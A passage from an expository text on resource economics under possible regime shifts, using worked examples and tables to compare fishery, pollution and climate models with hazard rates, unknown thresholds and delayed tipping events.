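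Either mistake leaves the manager worse off. In the example with g(Q) = 10 − Q, a manager at 8 who wrongly believes in a hazard rate retreats to 7 and gives up benefits worth 2.5 without reducing the risk, because 8 was already safe. A manager at 14 who wrongly believes in a fixed threshold retreats only to 10 when she should retreat to 7. The three units between 7 and 10 bring her benefits worth 4.5 but add 9 to the expected damage, and each year without a catastrophe makes her more confident that she was right to stop at 10.

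## What the event leaves behind: a lost stock, slower growth or higher risk

In the hazard-rate model, the risk of losing an aquifer permanently sometimes made it optimal to draw the aquifer down further than without that risk. This was never optimal when the manager could pay for repairs. Many real events fall between these extremes. *Essays on Natural Resources Management with Potential Regime Shift* (Ren 2014) reports that 40,000 people lost their jobs when the cod stock off Newfoundland collapsed in 1992, and that the local population shrank by a tenth over the next decade. On a coral reef, heavy fishing can help algae replace the coral. The fish already there survive the change, but the reef supports fewer fish afterwards.

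Polasky and colleagues put both kinds of event into one fishery model. They found that a manager should respond to them quite differently, even if the two are equally likely.

### What a fish left in the sea has to earn

In their symbols, s is the stock of fish, G(s) is its natural growth per year, and p is the price of a fish minus the cost of catching it. A low stock is dangerous here, so precaution means a higher s. If a full sea holds a stock of 1, then Q is 1 − s. Growth follows G₁ before the event and a less productive G₂ after it. The event has a hazard rate λ, which may rise as the fish get scarcer. V₁(s) and V₂(s) are the values of the fishery before and after the event, and a prime marks the change per extra unit of stock.

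The price stays the same however much the manager sells, so she has no reason to spread out her catch. She catches nothing while the stock is below its target and catches any surplus above the target at once. When the stock is at the target, she takes each year's growth. Without danger, the target is the stock s at which G₁′(s) = r. One more fish left in the sea then adds as much to next year's catch as the money from selling it would earn in interest.

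The possibility of an event changes this calculation in two ways. Each year there is a chance λ that a fish worth p becomes worth only V₂′(s), which costs λ(p − V₂′) on average. But if a fuller sea is a safer one, the extra fish also lowers the hazard rate, by −λ′, and so saves −λ′(V₁ − V₂) a year. The manager is at her target when the gains from leaving one more fish equal the costs:

pG₁′ − λ′(V₁ − V₂) = rp + λ(p − V₂′).

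Dividing by p and rearranging gives the general rule:

G₁′(s) = r + λ(1 − V₂′/p) + λ′(V₁ − V₂)/p.

The right-hand side is the return she requires from the last fish. Each extra fish adds less growth as the sea fills up, so a higher required return means a smaller stock. The middle term depends on what one more fish would be worth after the event, and the last term depends on how much the whole fishery would lose.

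### Collapse and slower growth

If the event kills all the fish, V₂ and V₂′ are both zero, and the middle term reduces to the hazard rate λ. The manager therefore adds λ to her discount rate, as she did when the event could ruin her aquifer.

If the event only slows growth, the existing fish survive. Slower growth justifies a smaller stock, so the manager immediately catches the surplus and sells it at the usual price. If she had left one extra fish in the sea before the event, she would now have one more to sell. V₂′ is therefore exactly p, and the middle term vanishes. The event makes the fishery as a whole less valuable, but an extra fish is worth as much as before, so she has no reason to discount it more heavily.

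In a numerical example, growth is s(1 − s) before the event and s(1 − s/0.75) after it, so the event cuts the sea's carrying capacity from 1 to 0.75. The discount rate is 5 per cent. If no event is possible, the best stock satisfies 1 − 2s = 0.05, which gives a stock of 0.475 and a yearly catch of 0.249. After the event, the best stock is 0.356 and the yearly catch is 0.187. A manager with a stock of 0.475 at the time of the event would catch the surplus of 0.119 on the first day. Including that catch, the fishery would be worth 3.86p, compared with 4.99p if no event were possible.

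To find the best stock before the event, she also needs V₁. If she holds the stock at s, she earns pG₁ a year until the event and has V₂ afterwards, so V₁ is (pG₁ + λV₂)/(r + λ). It follows that

V₁ − V₂ = (pG₁ − rV₂)/(r + λ).

In the example, V₂/p is s + 3.384 at any stock above 0.356. With a hazard rate of 0.1(1 − s), the rule for slower growth becomes

1 − 2s = 0.05 − 0.1 × [s(1 − s) − 0.05(s + 3.384)] / (0.15 − 0.1s),

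which gives a stock of about 0.503. The table compares the two events under different hazard rates.

| Hazard rate | Its value at s = 0.475 | Best stock if the fish collapse | Best stock if growth slows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0.475 | 0.475 |
| 0.05 | 5% | 0.450 | 0.475 |
| 0.06 − 0.01s | 5.5% | 0.459 | 0.478 |
| 0.1(1 − s) | 5.3% | 0.587 | 0.503 |

If the hazard is fixed, the manager fishes harder under the threat of collapse, but the threat of slower growth doesn't change how much she fishes until growth slows. If the hazard depends on the stock and the event slows growth, she always keeps more fish than she would without the threat. Polasky and colleagues prove this for any growth functions that fit their assumptions.

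For collapse, the last two rows show the tension that Reed found in fisheries. The hazard at the no-threat stock of 0.475 is almost the same in both rows. When the hazard falls by only 1 percentage point between an empty and a full sea, the best stock is 0.459, and when it falls by 10 points, the best stock is 0.587. If the hazard is 5 per cent at 0.475 and changes linearly with the stock, the threat of collapse makes the manager fish harder when the hazard falls by less than about 2 percentage points between an empty and a full sea.

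The table also shows that a worse event doesn't always call for more caution. The manager loses far more from a collapse than from slower growth, but this greater loss leads her to maintain a larger fish stock only when her fishing affects the risk strongly enough.

An event that kills some of the fish and slows the growth of the rest gives results between those for a lost stock and those for slower growth, according to Polasky and colleagues. They see their result for slower growth as support for the precautionary principle, which they say had lacked a rigorous basis except under rather limited conditions. But their result also requires that buyers will take any number of fish at the same price, because otherwise V₂′ does not equal p.

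### When extra fish are worth less

*The optimal management of renewable resources* (Ren and Polasky, 2014) drops the assumption of a fixed price. In its model, one more fish is worth less to people who already have plenty, and the number γ measures how quickly this value falls as the catch grows. If γ is 1, doubling the catch halves the value of one more fish. If γ is 2, doubling the catch cuts it to a quarter.

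A fish that survives the event may be worth more or less than before. The catch will be smaller, so each fish will matter more to the people who eat it, which is a reason to save fish for that time. Ren calls this the consumption-smoothing effect. But fish left in a poorer sea multiply more slowly, which makes them a worse investment. In a two-period version with a fixed hazard and a small event, the manager fishes harder if the percentage fall in the return on fish left in the sea exceeds γ times the percentage fall in the later catch. If the hazard falls as the stock grows, she also has the usual reason to fish less.

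Ren's infinite-horizon simulations show that either effect can be the stronger one. The event lowers either the sea's capacity or the growth rate of the fish by 5 per cent, and the hazard is 10 per cent a year at the no-threat stock. When the growth rate falls, the manager nearly always keeps more fish in the sea. The exception is a slow-growing species with a fixed hazard and a γ below about 0.4. When the capacity falls, she fishes harder for any γ below 2 if the hazard is fixed. She may also fish harder if the hazard depends weakly on the stock and the species grows slowly.

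A loss of carrying capacity and a fall in the growth rate call for different preparation because they leave the manager with different amounts of surplus fish. By Ren's formula for the best stock, a 5 per cent loss of capacity lowers that stock by 5 per cent. For a fast-growing species, a 5 per cent fall in the growth rate lowers it by only about 0.2 per cent, although the catch falls by about 5 per cent. After a loss of capacity, an unprepared manager has more fish than the new best stock and catches more for a while to remove the surplus. Because fish will be plentiful then, she does better to catch some of them before the event. After a fall in the growth rate, she has almost no surplus and has to cut her catch suddenly, so she does better to build up the stock in advance.

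So when the event merely slows growth, even a fixed hazard can make it optimal to fish more or to fish less. Economists' estimates of γ don't settle which. Those that Ren cites run from about 0.4 to a little over 3, and within that range the threat of a lost capacity can justify either. The more robust part of Polasky and colleagues' result is that precaution is optimal when the hazard responds strongly enough to the stock.

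### Pollution that does more harm afterwards

The answer is clearer for pollution, at least if the event makes it more harmful. *Regime Shifts and Uncertainty in Pollution Control* (de Zeeuw and Zemel) assumes that damage grows with the square of the pollution stock and that the event permanently raises that damage by some multiple. The manager then pollutes less in the long run even if she can't affect the hazard, because some of what she emits today will remain after the event, when each unit does more harm.

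An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose that emitting E units a year is worth E − E²/2 and that 5 per cent of the pollution decays each year. A stock of Q does 0.0025Q² of damage a year before the event and four times as much after it. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, de Zeeuw and Zemel's formulas give a no-event target of 10 and a best stock of 4 once the event has happened. The next table shows the best long-run stock before the event, both for this event and for one that ends everything, including the damage.

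| What the event does | Hazard of 5% a year at every level | Hazard of 0.5% a year per unit of pollution |
|---|---|---|
| Makes pollution four times as harmful | 7.6 | 6.9 |
| Ends everything | 12.0 | 12.1 |

If the event ends everything, the extra discounting leads the manager to pollute more, as in Clarke and Reed's model. The rising hazard barely restrains her, because at a stock of 12 the pollution has already used up most of the value she could lose. As the harm after the event grows without limit, the best stock in the first row falls towards zero, while the one in the second row stays near 12. A modeller who treats a very bad event as the end of all value can therefore recommend more pollution when people will have to live with the consequences and the best policy is to pollute less.

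De Zeeuw and Zemel also find that the manager may keep pollution lower before the event than afterwards, which in the example means below 4. Before the event, lower pollution reduces the chance that it happens as well as limiting the damage. She would keep it lower only if the hazard rose very steeply with pollution. At the post-event stock, λ′(Q) × Q must exceed 2(r + λ), so the hazard there must grow faster than the square of pollution. If the hazard were 1 per cent a year at a stock of 4, each further unit would have to add more than 3 percentage points.

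What the event leaves behind matters even if the manager knows where the threshold is. She should never cross a known threshold in Tsur and Zemel's aquifer model, but sometimes should in de Zeeuw and Zemel's model. Suppose the threshold in the example is at a stock of 1. Staying there for ever would allow emissions of only 0.05 a year and be worth about 0.9, while crossing and living with the greater harm is worth about 2.4. If the threshold is at 3, staying is worth 2.3 and crossing only 1.2. The two options are worth the same when the threshold is at about 2.1, so she crosses any threshold below that and stops at any between that and her no-event target. In both cases she emits less from the start than she would without a threshold.

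She may also be able to prepare for the harm. A flat coastal country such as the Netherlands can strengthen its dikes in case other countries don't cut their emissions enough. De Zeeuw and Zemel model this as equipment that the manager must buy before the event to reduce the harm afterward. The equipment is more useful when the event happens at a higher level of pollution. If it's cheap, she buys it at once, and if it's very expensive, she never does. At prices in between, she waits until pollution reaches a certain level and risks the event coming first. The option to buy the equipment raises her emissions even before she buys it.

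### Saving for a poorer economy

An economy can prepare for a disaster by building up machines, buildings and other capital. *Climate Tipping and Economic Growth* (van der Ploeg and de Zeeuw, 2015) studies an event that permanently lowers what the economy can produce with given amounts of capital and energy. Its hazard rate rises with the amount of carbon in the air. Even if people can't change the hazard, they have a reason to save, because they will be poorer after the event and value each unit of consumption more.

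The "precautionary return" measures the strength of this reason. It is the hazard rate multiplied by the proportion by which the event raises the value of an extra unit of capital:

θ = λ × (value of a unit of capital after the event / its value before − 1).

This is the middle term of the fishery rule with its sign reversed. Suppose the hazard is 2.5 per cent a year, the event would cut consumption by 10 per cent, and γ is 2. A unit of capital would then be worth about 23 per cent more after the event, and θ would be about 0.6 per cent a year. If the required return on capital would otherwise be 5 per cent, it falls to about 4.4 per cent, so the economy should build more capital. If the event ended everything, θ would be −λ, and people would save less.

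In the 2018 version of the paper, van der Ploeg and de Zeeuw add that the saving response to a non-terminal event can also be negative if the event's effects take long enough to arrive.

More capital increases demand for fuel, so extra saving alone would raise emissions. If the hazard doesn't depend on carbon, and carbon does no other harm, the best carbon price is zero. If the hazard rises with carbon, emitters should pay a price proportional to that rise and to the welfare the event would destroy. The government then needs both extra saving and a carbon price, though the carbon price partly undoes the increase in capital.

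In Eco-Business' *Climate catastrophe*, van der Ploeg and de Zeeuw report results from their model, calibrated to the world economy. The carbon price is $15 a tonne of CO₂ if the possible event is ignored, $55 if it is included and the hazard rises linearly with carbon, and $71 if the hazard rises at an increasing rate. The precautionary return is 0.6 per cent a year in the linear case and 0.5 per cent in the other, which is lower because the higher carbon price makes the event less likely.

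The $71 price has three parts: $6 for ordinary damage from gradual warming, $52 for making the event less likely, and $14 for the harm that today's carbon would do after the event (they sum to $72 because of rounding). Most of the price therefore depends on how fast the hazard rises with carbon, which is very hard to measure for an event that hasn't happened yet. The figures show how much a tipping point could matter, but they are weak evidence for any particular price.

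### When one event makes another likelier

An event can also be harmful simply because it makes a later one more likely. If warming releases methane from permafrost, for example, the methane adds to the warming and can bring other tipping points closer.

Suppose a later disaster would cause a loss of 100, and a first event raises the disaster's hazard rate from 1 to 3 per cent a year. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, the expected discounted loss from the disaster rises from 100 × 0.01/0.06, or about 17, to 100 × 0.03/0.08, or 37.5. The first event therefore adds about 21 to the expected loss, even if it does no direct harm.

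The fishery rule also covers this case. Suppose the fish are safe from collapse at first, and the event only exposes them to a 5 per cent yearly chance of it. The manager notices at once and reduces the stock to 0.45, the target for a fishery with that risk. She sells the surplus at the usual price, so V₂′ is again p. If the hazard of the first event is fixed, she holds the stock at 0.475 beforehand, as she would without the threat. If the hazard is 0.1(1 − s), she holds about 0.538, which is between the 0.503 for slower growth and the 0.587 for an immediate collapse.

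Several economists have added tipping points to DICE, William Nordhaus's widely used model of the climate and the economy. Van der Ploeg and de Zeeuw write that Derek Lemoine and Christian Traeger's 2014 version has a threshold at an unknown temperature, while Yongyang Cai, Thomas Lontzek and their co-authors used a hazard rate for the onset of a lasting increase in the damage from warming.

In both designs, the possibility of tipping raises the best carbon price. Guillouet and Martimort (2026), in *Acting in the Darkness*, write that the increase is substantial in Lemoine and Traeger's 2014 and 2016 models, the second of which deals with climate "dominoes", and that Cai and Lontzek (2019) reach a similar result. The designs differ on whether stopping makes people safe, so their agreement is reassuring. But in both, society has to live with the damage after the event, which favours precaution.

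### A crossing that nobody sees

In the models so far, the manager notices the event as soon as it happens. Guillouet and Martimort study a tipping point that she can cross without knowing it. The crossing itself does no harm, but from then on there is a fixed chance each year of a catastrophe that ends all income.

In their main example, acting at a rate of x each year brings in 2x − x²/2 and adds x to the stock. A manager who didn't care about the future would choose x = 2. The discount rate is 1 per cent. Beyond the tipping point, the hazard rate is 1 a year, so the catastrophe comes after one year on average.

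If the manager knows that the tipping point is at a stock of 10, she starts at a rate of only 0.59 and gradually slows to 0.20. She reaches 10 after almost 25 years, then immediately raises her rate to 2 because restraint can no longer help her. She crosses the point knowingly because a rate of zero brings no benefit in this model, so, like Kemp's cake eater, she can't gain by stopping for good. The model therefore shows how fast to approach a danger but is of little use for deciding where to stop.

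Now suppose she thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that she crossed the point before she began, and a 10 per cent chance that it is at 10. She starts at 1.85, more than three times as fast, because she has most likely crossed it already and has about a year left to take what she can.

If she goes three years without a catastrophe, the probability that she has already crossed the point falls from 90 to 31 per cent, and after five years it is about 6 per cent. She slows down because she now seems to have something left to protect. From just before the end of the fifth year, she acts more cautiously than the manager who knew all along that the point was at 10. Because of her fast start, she still reaches 10 sooner, after about 18 years.

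Guillouet and Martimort call this the "pseudo-learning effect". Good news makes the decision-maker more careful, whereas people often treat a run of good luck as a reason to go further. The learning is "pseudo" because her only news is that she has survived, and her plan already allows for that, as it did when a crossing was immediately apparent.

Her beliefs now depend on how she reached the highest stock so far, as well as on its level. Her survival is good evidence that the tipping point is still ahead if she reached that stock quickly and then held it almost constant for years, but it's hardly any evidence if she has only just reached it.

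If the tipping point could be anywhere up to some maximum, a manager who would not notice the crossing at once speeds up again as she nears the maximum, because by then she has almost certainly crossed the tipping point. A manager who would notice at once holds back until the very end.

By this logic, a manager who wrongly believes that it is already too late can do great harm. *Institutional Design for Environmental Acts* (Guillouet and Martimort, 2026) models a law that can't specify what to do in every situation and so leaves decisions to officials who see the stock but have biased beliefs. Limiting what these officials may do early on can make society better off. In the example, an official who was wrongly 90 per cent sure that the tipping point had been passed would start at 1.85 when 0.59 was right. A cap would prevent the worst of that mistake, but it would also hold back an official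 who had good reason to think that the point had been passed, so the case for a cap depends on how far society trusts its officials' beliefs.

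## Why more uncertainty can justify less precaution

*Optimal management of an ecosystem with an unknown threshold* (Brozović and Schlenker, 2011) uses a model of a polluted ecosystem to show that, as uncertainty about the threshold grows, the precaution a manager should take can rise, peak and then fall. The same happens in the earlier worked example, where the next unit of stock brings a gain of 10 − Q and crossing the threshold causes a loss of 50.

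### The same threshold, spread more widely

Suppose the manager thinks the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere between 10 − w and 10 + w. Her best guess is always 10, which is also the no-event target, and a larger w means only that she is less sure where the threshold is. She starts at a stock of zero.

| w | Possible thresholds | She stops at | Precaution | Chance of the event | Expected net gain |
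|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0% | 50 |
| 2 | 8 to 12 | 8 | 2 | 0% | 48 |
| 5 | 5 to 15 | 5 | 5 | 0% | 37.5 |
| 6 | 4 to 16 | 5.32 | 4.68 | 11% | 33.2 |
| 10 | 0 to 20 | 6.34 | 3.66 | 32% | 21.7 |

Every level below 10 − w is safe, so she goes at least that far. The first risky unit would gain her w, but it has a 1/(2w) chance of crossing the threshold, so its expected damage is 25/w. If w is 2, the gain is 2 and the expected damage is 12.5, so she stops at the edge of the safe range. If w is 5, the gain and the expected damage are both 5. If w is above 5, the first risky unit is worth taking, and she continues until the gain from the next unit, 10 − Q, equals its expected damage, 50/(10 + w − Q).

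A wider range brings the lowest possible threshold closer to where the manager starts, which makes her more cautious. But it also spreads the same total probability over more units, so each one is less likely to cross the threshold. At a stock of 6, for example, the next unit carries no risk if w is below 4. The risk is 12.5 per cent when w is 4, 10 per cent when it is 6 and 7.1 per cent when it is 10. That unit brings in about 4, while the expected damage in these three cases is 6.25, 5 and 3.57, so of the three managers, only the least certain goes past 6.

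In a similar example from Pannell, a manager knows that the threshold is at 0.5, so moving from 0.49 to 0.51 raises the chance of disaster from zero to 100 per cent. If 0.5 is only her best guess and she is very unsure of it, the same move raises the chance by 4 percentage points.

The pattern in the table doesn't require a reversible threshold, since the loss of 50 may be final.

The least certain manager takes less precaution than she would at a w of 5 because each unit she gives up reduces her risk by less, not because she is safer. The last two columns of the table show that she faces a 32 per cent chance of the event and can expect less than half of what she would gain if she knew where the threshold was.

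### A lake that can recover

The full model is in Brozović and Schlenker (2007), in *Resilience, Uncertainty, and the Role of Economics in Ecosystem Management*. They adapted it from a lake model by Peterson, Carpenter and Brock (2003), in *Uncertainty and the management of multistate ecosystems*. The stock Q is the phosphorus in the lake. A proportion B of it carries over from one year to the next, nature adds b, and people add a loading l, for example by farming the land nearby. A random amount v, which averages zero, also comes in or goes missing each year. Next year's stock is therefore

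BQ + b + l + v, plus r if this sum reaches the threshold Q_c.

The extra loading r is phosphorus that the lake recycles once it has tipped into its bad state. The threshold is reversible because the recycling stops as soon as the sum falls back below Q_c.

Each year society gains kl from being able to pollute and loses Q² from living with the pollution. The manager values next year's benefits at δ times this year's. Before she knows v, she can choose the planned stock, c = BQ + b + l, by setting the loading. The best c turns out to be the same every year, however polluted the lake is now, because she can make up for any surprise with next year's loading. If the threshold is known and v has a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the best plan satisfies

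c = (k/2)(1/δ − B) − rP − fD/2,

where

P = 1 − Φ((Q_c − c)/σ), f = φ((Q_c − c)/σ)/σ and D = r(Bk + 2Q_c + r).

Φ and φ are the standard normal distribution and its density. (Brozović and Schlenker allow for a second random term, which drops out if it varies equally in both states.)

The first term is the no-event target. Another unit of loading is worth k today, but next year it does 2Q of harm and leaves room for B fewer units of new loading. At the target, the gain today equals the discounted loss next year.

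The second term offsets recycling. P is the chance that the lake ends up in the bad state, so rP is the expected amount of recycled phosphorus. Subtracting it keeps the expected stock at the target, so this reduction doesn't count as precaution.

All the precaution comes from the third term. D is the present value lost when recycling starts at the threshold, and f is the increase in the chance of starting it per extra unit of planned stock. If the expected stock is p units below the target, another unit would bring a net gain of 2p, so she stops raising the planned stock where 2p = fD. This is the earlier rule g = hD, except that she faces the risk again each year even if she holds the planned stock constant, as in the hazard-rate model.

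### Noise in the lake

Brozović and Schlenker take their parameters from Peterson and colleagues: k is 1.5, δ is 0.99, B is 0.1, b is 0.02 and r is 0.2. These give a target of 0.683. Suppose the threshold is at 0.9 and the manager knows this. She loses 0.43 if the stock crosses it, about as much as the lake's net benefit in a normal year. Solving the formula for several amounts of noise gives the results below. The stock is measured from a baseline, so it can be negative.

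| Standard deviation of v | Planned stock, c | Precaution | Chance of crossing each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.683 | 0.000 | about 0% |
| 0.14 | 0.607 | 0.071 | 2% |
| 0.35 | 0.519 | 0.136 | 14% |
| 1 | 0.531 | 0.080 | 36% |

The second row uses the noise from Peterson and colleagues' lake. With much less noise, the lake almost never reaches the threshold, so the manager has little to guard against. With much more noise, the weather mostly determines which state the lake is in. If she lowers her plan by 0.1 when the standard deviation is 0.35, the chance of crossing falls from 14 to about 8 per cent. When the standard deviation is 1, the same reduction lowers the chance only from 36 to 32 per cent.

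Precaution is greatest when the standard deviation of the noise roughly equals the distance from the planned stock to the threshold. When the noise is smaller, it rarely carries the stock across the threshold. When it is larger, a small change in the planned stock has less effect on the chance of crossing. As the noise grows without limit, that chance approaches one half and precaution approaches zero.

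The pattern also appears when the threshold is below the target. With the threshold at 0.5 and no noise, the manager stops just short of it, a precaution of 0.18. Precaution rises to 0.26 when the noise has a standard deviation of 0.14 and falls to 0.13 when the standard deviation is 0.4. Brozović and Schlenker prove that, whatever the other parameters, more noise raises optimal precaution at some position of the threshold, and that for any given threshold, optimal precaution eventually falls as noise increases.

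### Doubt in the manager's mind

The noise is a property of the lake, and better science wouldn't remove it. The manager may also be unsure where the threshold is, in which case she averages the last two terms of the formula over her beliefs about its location.

Suppose the noise stays at 0.14 and her best guess is that the threshold lies 0.2 above the target. If she is certain of this, precaution is 0.080. Precaution rises to 0.095 if her belief has a standard deviation of 0.1, and to 0.112 if the standard deviation is 0.25. It then falls to 0.102 at 0.4 and 0.055 at 1.

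Uncertainty about the threshold has the same effect as noise because, when the manager sets this year's loading, it hardly matters whether a surprise comes from the weather or from her own ignorance. If her beliefs about the threshold are normally distributed, the variance of those beliefs and the variance of the weather affect the chance of crossing only through their sum. Over many years the difference should matter a great deal, since she could learn about the threshold but not about next year's weather. Brozović and Schlenker leave out this learning, so their manager holds the same beliefs every year, even after seeing the lake tip. Rogers (2013), in *Managing ecological systems with unknown threshold locations*, adds learning and finds that managers generally accept more risk of crossing to gain information.

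### A manager who leaves out the threshold

Peterson and colleagues had drawn a different lesson from their lake model, and in their title they call the manager's behaviour "an apparently rational route to collapse". *Using Numerical Dynamic Programming to Compare Passive and Active Learning* (Bond and Loomis, 2008) reuses the model and describes the manager as choosing between two theories, one in which the lake never recycles phosphorus and one in which it always does. She acts on her current beliefs and updates them after seeing what happens, but never plans an action in order to learn from it.

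With the parameters above, someone who believes the first theory plans a stock of 0.683, while someone who believes the second plans 0.483 because they expect recycling to add 0.2. Both expect a final stock of 0.683, and neither keeps any distance from a threshold, since neither theory contains one.

Suppose the threshold is really at 0.7. While the lake is clear, the evidence favours the first theory and the manager plans 0.683. Then a wet year carries the stock past 0.7 and recycling begins. The evidence now favours the second theory, so she cuts the loading by 0.2, which brings the stock below 0.7 and stops the recycling. After enough clear years she returns to the first theory and raises the loading, leaving the lake vulnerable to the next wet year. This cycle of collapse and recovery can repeat forever, even though she follows her favoured theory at each point.

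James Clark, who introduced the paper in a special feature of the journal *Ecology*, took it to show that even "correct" models don't guarantee wise decisions. In *Uncertainty in Ecological Inference and Forecasting* (2003), he blamed the inherent unpredictability of such systems. Brozović and Schlenker blamed the manager's choice of theories, because she isn't allowed to recognise that a threshold exists. Their explanation seems better. By their formula, a manager who knew the threshold was at 0.7 would plan a stock of about 0.50 and cross it in about 7 per cent of years, while one who plans 0.683 would cross it in about 45 per cent.

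Later work on fisheries supports them. *Avoiding tipping points in fisheries management through Gaussian Process Dynamic Programming* (2014) simulates fish stocks with a tipping point that the manager hasn't yet seen. Standard statistical methods tend to select a model without one, which leads to harvests that guarantee extinction. A more flexible method, whose predictions remain uncertain at stock levels outside the data, avoids the crash. In *The Forecast Trap*, the fishery can decline while the manager becomes increasingly convinced that she is using the best model. This can happen when the true process isn't among the models she considers and more than one process would justify the same policy.

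Wide uncertainty can justify less precaution, but it doesn't justify ignoring the threshold. In Brozović and Schlenker's model, a manager who only suspects that a threshold exists should still take some precaution, unless her uncertainty is so wide that the amount is negligible.

### Two meanings of "more uncertainty"

Brozović and Schlenker cite Tsur and Zemel as finding that more uncertainty always makes the manager more careful when only the threshold's position is unknown. This seems to contradict the argument above, but in Tsur and Zemel's model "more uncertainty" means a higher hazard, and a higher hazard at every level must make the manager stop sooner.

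In the worked example with thresholds from 0 to 20, the threshold hazard was 1/(20 − Q) and she stopped at 6.34. If the hazard were twice as high at every level, she would stop at 3.82. Doubling the hazard lowers the expected threshold from 10 to 6.7 and the standard deviation from 5.8 to 4.7. She is more careful because she thinks the threshold is closer, even though she is more certain where it is.

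Widening the range around a fixed centre raises the hazard at some levels and lowers it at others. As w goes from 2 to 10, the hazard rises from zero to 5.9 per cent at a stock of 3, but falls from 25 to 8.3 per cent at a stock of 8. Whether the manager becomes more careful depends on whether the hazard rises or falls at the unit where she would otherwise have stopped.

Both results are therefore correct. When scientists say a threshold is "more uncertain than previously thought", they may mean it could be lower than anyone had assumed, which is a reason for caution in either model. They may also mean it could be almost anywhere, which is not always a reason for caution.

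Brozović and Schlenker give another reason for the difference. In their lake model, a large random fall in pollution can restore the good state without effort by the manager, so noise sometimes helps her. This may strengthen the effect, but the effect doesn't depend on it, because precaution also falls in the worked example, where crossing the threshold is irreversible.

They also suspect that others had seen the pattern without recognising it. Two earlier numerical studies of lakes, both by Carpenter, Ludwig and Brock (1999 and 2003), suggested that more doubt about the threshold always calls for more precaution. Some of their results show the same rise and fall, but the 1999 study doesn't mention it and the 2003 study treats it as an error of the numerical method.

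### When the damage is large

The greater the damage, the wider uncertainty must spread before precaution starts to fall. In the worked example, this happens when w reaches the square root of D/2, which is 5 for a loss of 50 and 10 for a loss of 200. A manager facing a loss of 200 becomes more careful as w rises to 10, at which point she stays at zero.

Readers raised this objection in the comments under Pannell's article. One of them, Thomas Brinsmead, imagined someone picking berries in fog near a cliff, who keeps well away from anywhere the edge might be because a few more berries aren't worth a fatal fall. He thought the optimum would move substantially if the loss from crossing were ten or more times the corresponding benefits, compared with about one and a half times in Pannell's example. Pannell replied that his model already gives this result, since higher damage always calls for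 stronger management. He doubted that the benefits of avoiding a threshold often exceed the costs by so much, because major environmental projects tend to be expensive. That is a claim about particular cases, and it would be hard to defend for a collapse that people couldn't survive or repair.

Crossing the lake's threshold at 0.9 loses the manager only about a year's net benefit, and she can undo it the following year. Brozović and Schlenker expect that an irreversible threshold would give the manager an even larger incentive to stay away from it.

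The shape of her beliefs matters too. Suppose she thinks the threshold is either at 4.23 or at 15.77, with equal probability. The average and standard deviation are the same as for a threshold equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 20, but she stops at 4.23 instead of 6.34, because going on would give her an even chance of losing 50 or gaining about 17. If the two possible thresholds move further apart while staying centred on 10, she stops earlier, and her stopping point eventually falls to zero. More uncertainty justifies less precaution only if the probability is spread thinly over many possible thresholds, which is not the case when there are two rival theories, each with a definite threshold.

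The starting point can remove the effect altogether. A manager who has already reached 8 safely stays there for any w between 2 and 23, because 8 is then inside her equilibrium interval. (In the lake, the starting stock makes no difference, since the manager resets her plan every year.)

All these calculations also assume that she trusts her probabilities, and a manager who doesn't may want to be more careful than they imply.

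### Why two sides can agree on the science and still disagree

Brozović and Schlenker use their result to explain a common disagreement among regulators. Some want to cut pollution immediately and keep it low until there is less uncertainty, while others want no costly cuts until then. The two sides may share the same aims and understanding of the ecosystem, and differ only in how uncertain they are about the threshold.

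In the worked example, two managers could both have a mean estimate of 10 for the threshold, assume a loss of 50 and want the largest expected gain. A manager who thinks the threshold lies between 8 and 12 stops at 8, while one who thinks it lies between 5 and 15 stops at 5.

They may also disagree about how to respond to new research. Suppose a survey halves the range of possible thresholds and leaves the centre at 10. A manager who had set w at 10 should now plan to stop at 5 instead of 6.34, so she becomes more careful. One who had set w at 5 should now plan to stop at 7.5 instead of 5. A survey would usually move the centre as well, and that shift could easily outweigh the effect of the narrower range.

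The 2007 version applies the argument to climate change, but its example fits less well. Pessimists and optimists both expect the threshold to be 0.2 above the target, with a standard deviation of 0.4 for the pessimists and 0.1 for the optimists. Brozović and Schlenker's formula gives them similar levels of precaution today, 0.102 for the pessimists and 0.095 for the optimists. Learning more would have opposite effects on the two groups. If the pessimists' standard deviation fell to 0.25, their precaution would rise to 0.112, while certainty would lower the optimists' to 0.080. Yet people who want to cut emissions until the science is clearer presumably expect to ease the cuts afterwards, as the optimists rather than the pessimists do here.

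Brozović and Schlenker also do not show that real regulators hold such beliefs, so their explanation of the disagreement is possible but untested. It would be fairly easy to test by asking each side for the lowest and highest thresholds it considers plausible.

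## When a crossing shows itself only later

If crossing a threshold triggers the event immediately, a manager who hasn't seen the event can be certain she hasn't crossed, even if she is very unsure where the threshold lies. But many events happen only long after the crossing. The Greenland ice sheet may already have passed the point at which most of it will melt, and nobody could tell yet. Habitat loss can also doom species that are still alive, which biologists call an extinction debt.

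Liski and Salanié, whose paper is forthcoming in *The Review of Economic Studies*, build this doubt into their model. Crossing the threshold triggers the event, but it arrives only after a delay of unknown length, and the manager sees nothing in between. They compare her to a skater on thin ice, who can turn back after the first crack but can't stop the ice from breaking. Turning back still helps because the damage depends on how far she is from the shore when the ice breaks. Guillouet and Martimort's manager also doesn't know whether she has already crossed the threshold, but she can't gain by stopping for good or make the catastrophe milder.

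### The legacy of past steps

The legacy, π, is the probability that past actions have already triggered the event, given that it hasn't arrived. Liski and Salanié assume that a triggered event has a constant hazard rate λ, so it arrives after 1/λ years on average. The legacy is then

π = A / [A + 1 − F(Q)],

where Q is the highest stock so far and 1 − F(Q) is the original probability that the threshold lies above it. A is the probability that the manager has crossed the threshold and the event is still on its way. To find A, she takes each level she has tried and multiplies its original probability by e^(−λt), where t is the number of years since she first reached it.

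Suppose the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 20, and λ is 20 per cent a year, so the delay averages five years. If the manager raises the stock from 0 to 6 in one step, the legacy is 30 per cent. After five years without an event, A has fallen from 0.30 to 0.11, and the legacy is 0.11/(0.11 + 0.70), or 14 per cent.

If she now raises the stock to 7, she runs a 1 in 14 chance of crossing the threshold, assuming she hasn't already, and the legacy rises to 20 per cent. The legacy then takes a little over two quiet years to fall back to 14 per cent. In general, it rises when h(Q)q, the yearly chance of a new crossing, is greater than λπ, the chance that an old one shows itself this year. At a stock of 6 and a legacy of 14 per cent, she could add about 0.4 units a year without changing the legacy.

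Managers with the same stock can therefore have very different legacies.

| How the stock rose from 0 to 6 | Legacy today |
|---|---|
| In one step, today | 30% |
| Steadily over the past ten years | 16% |
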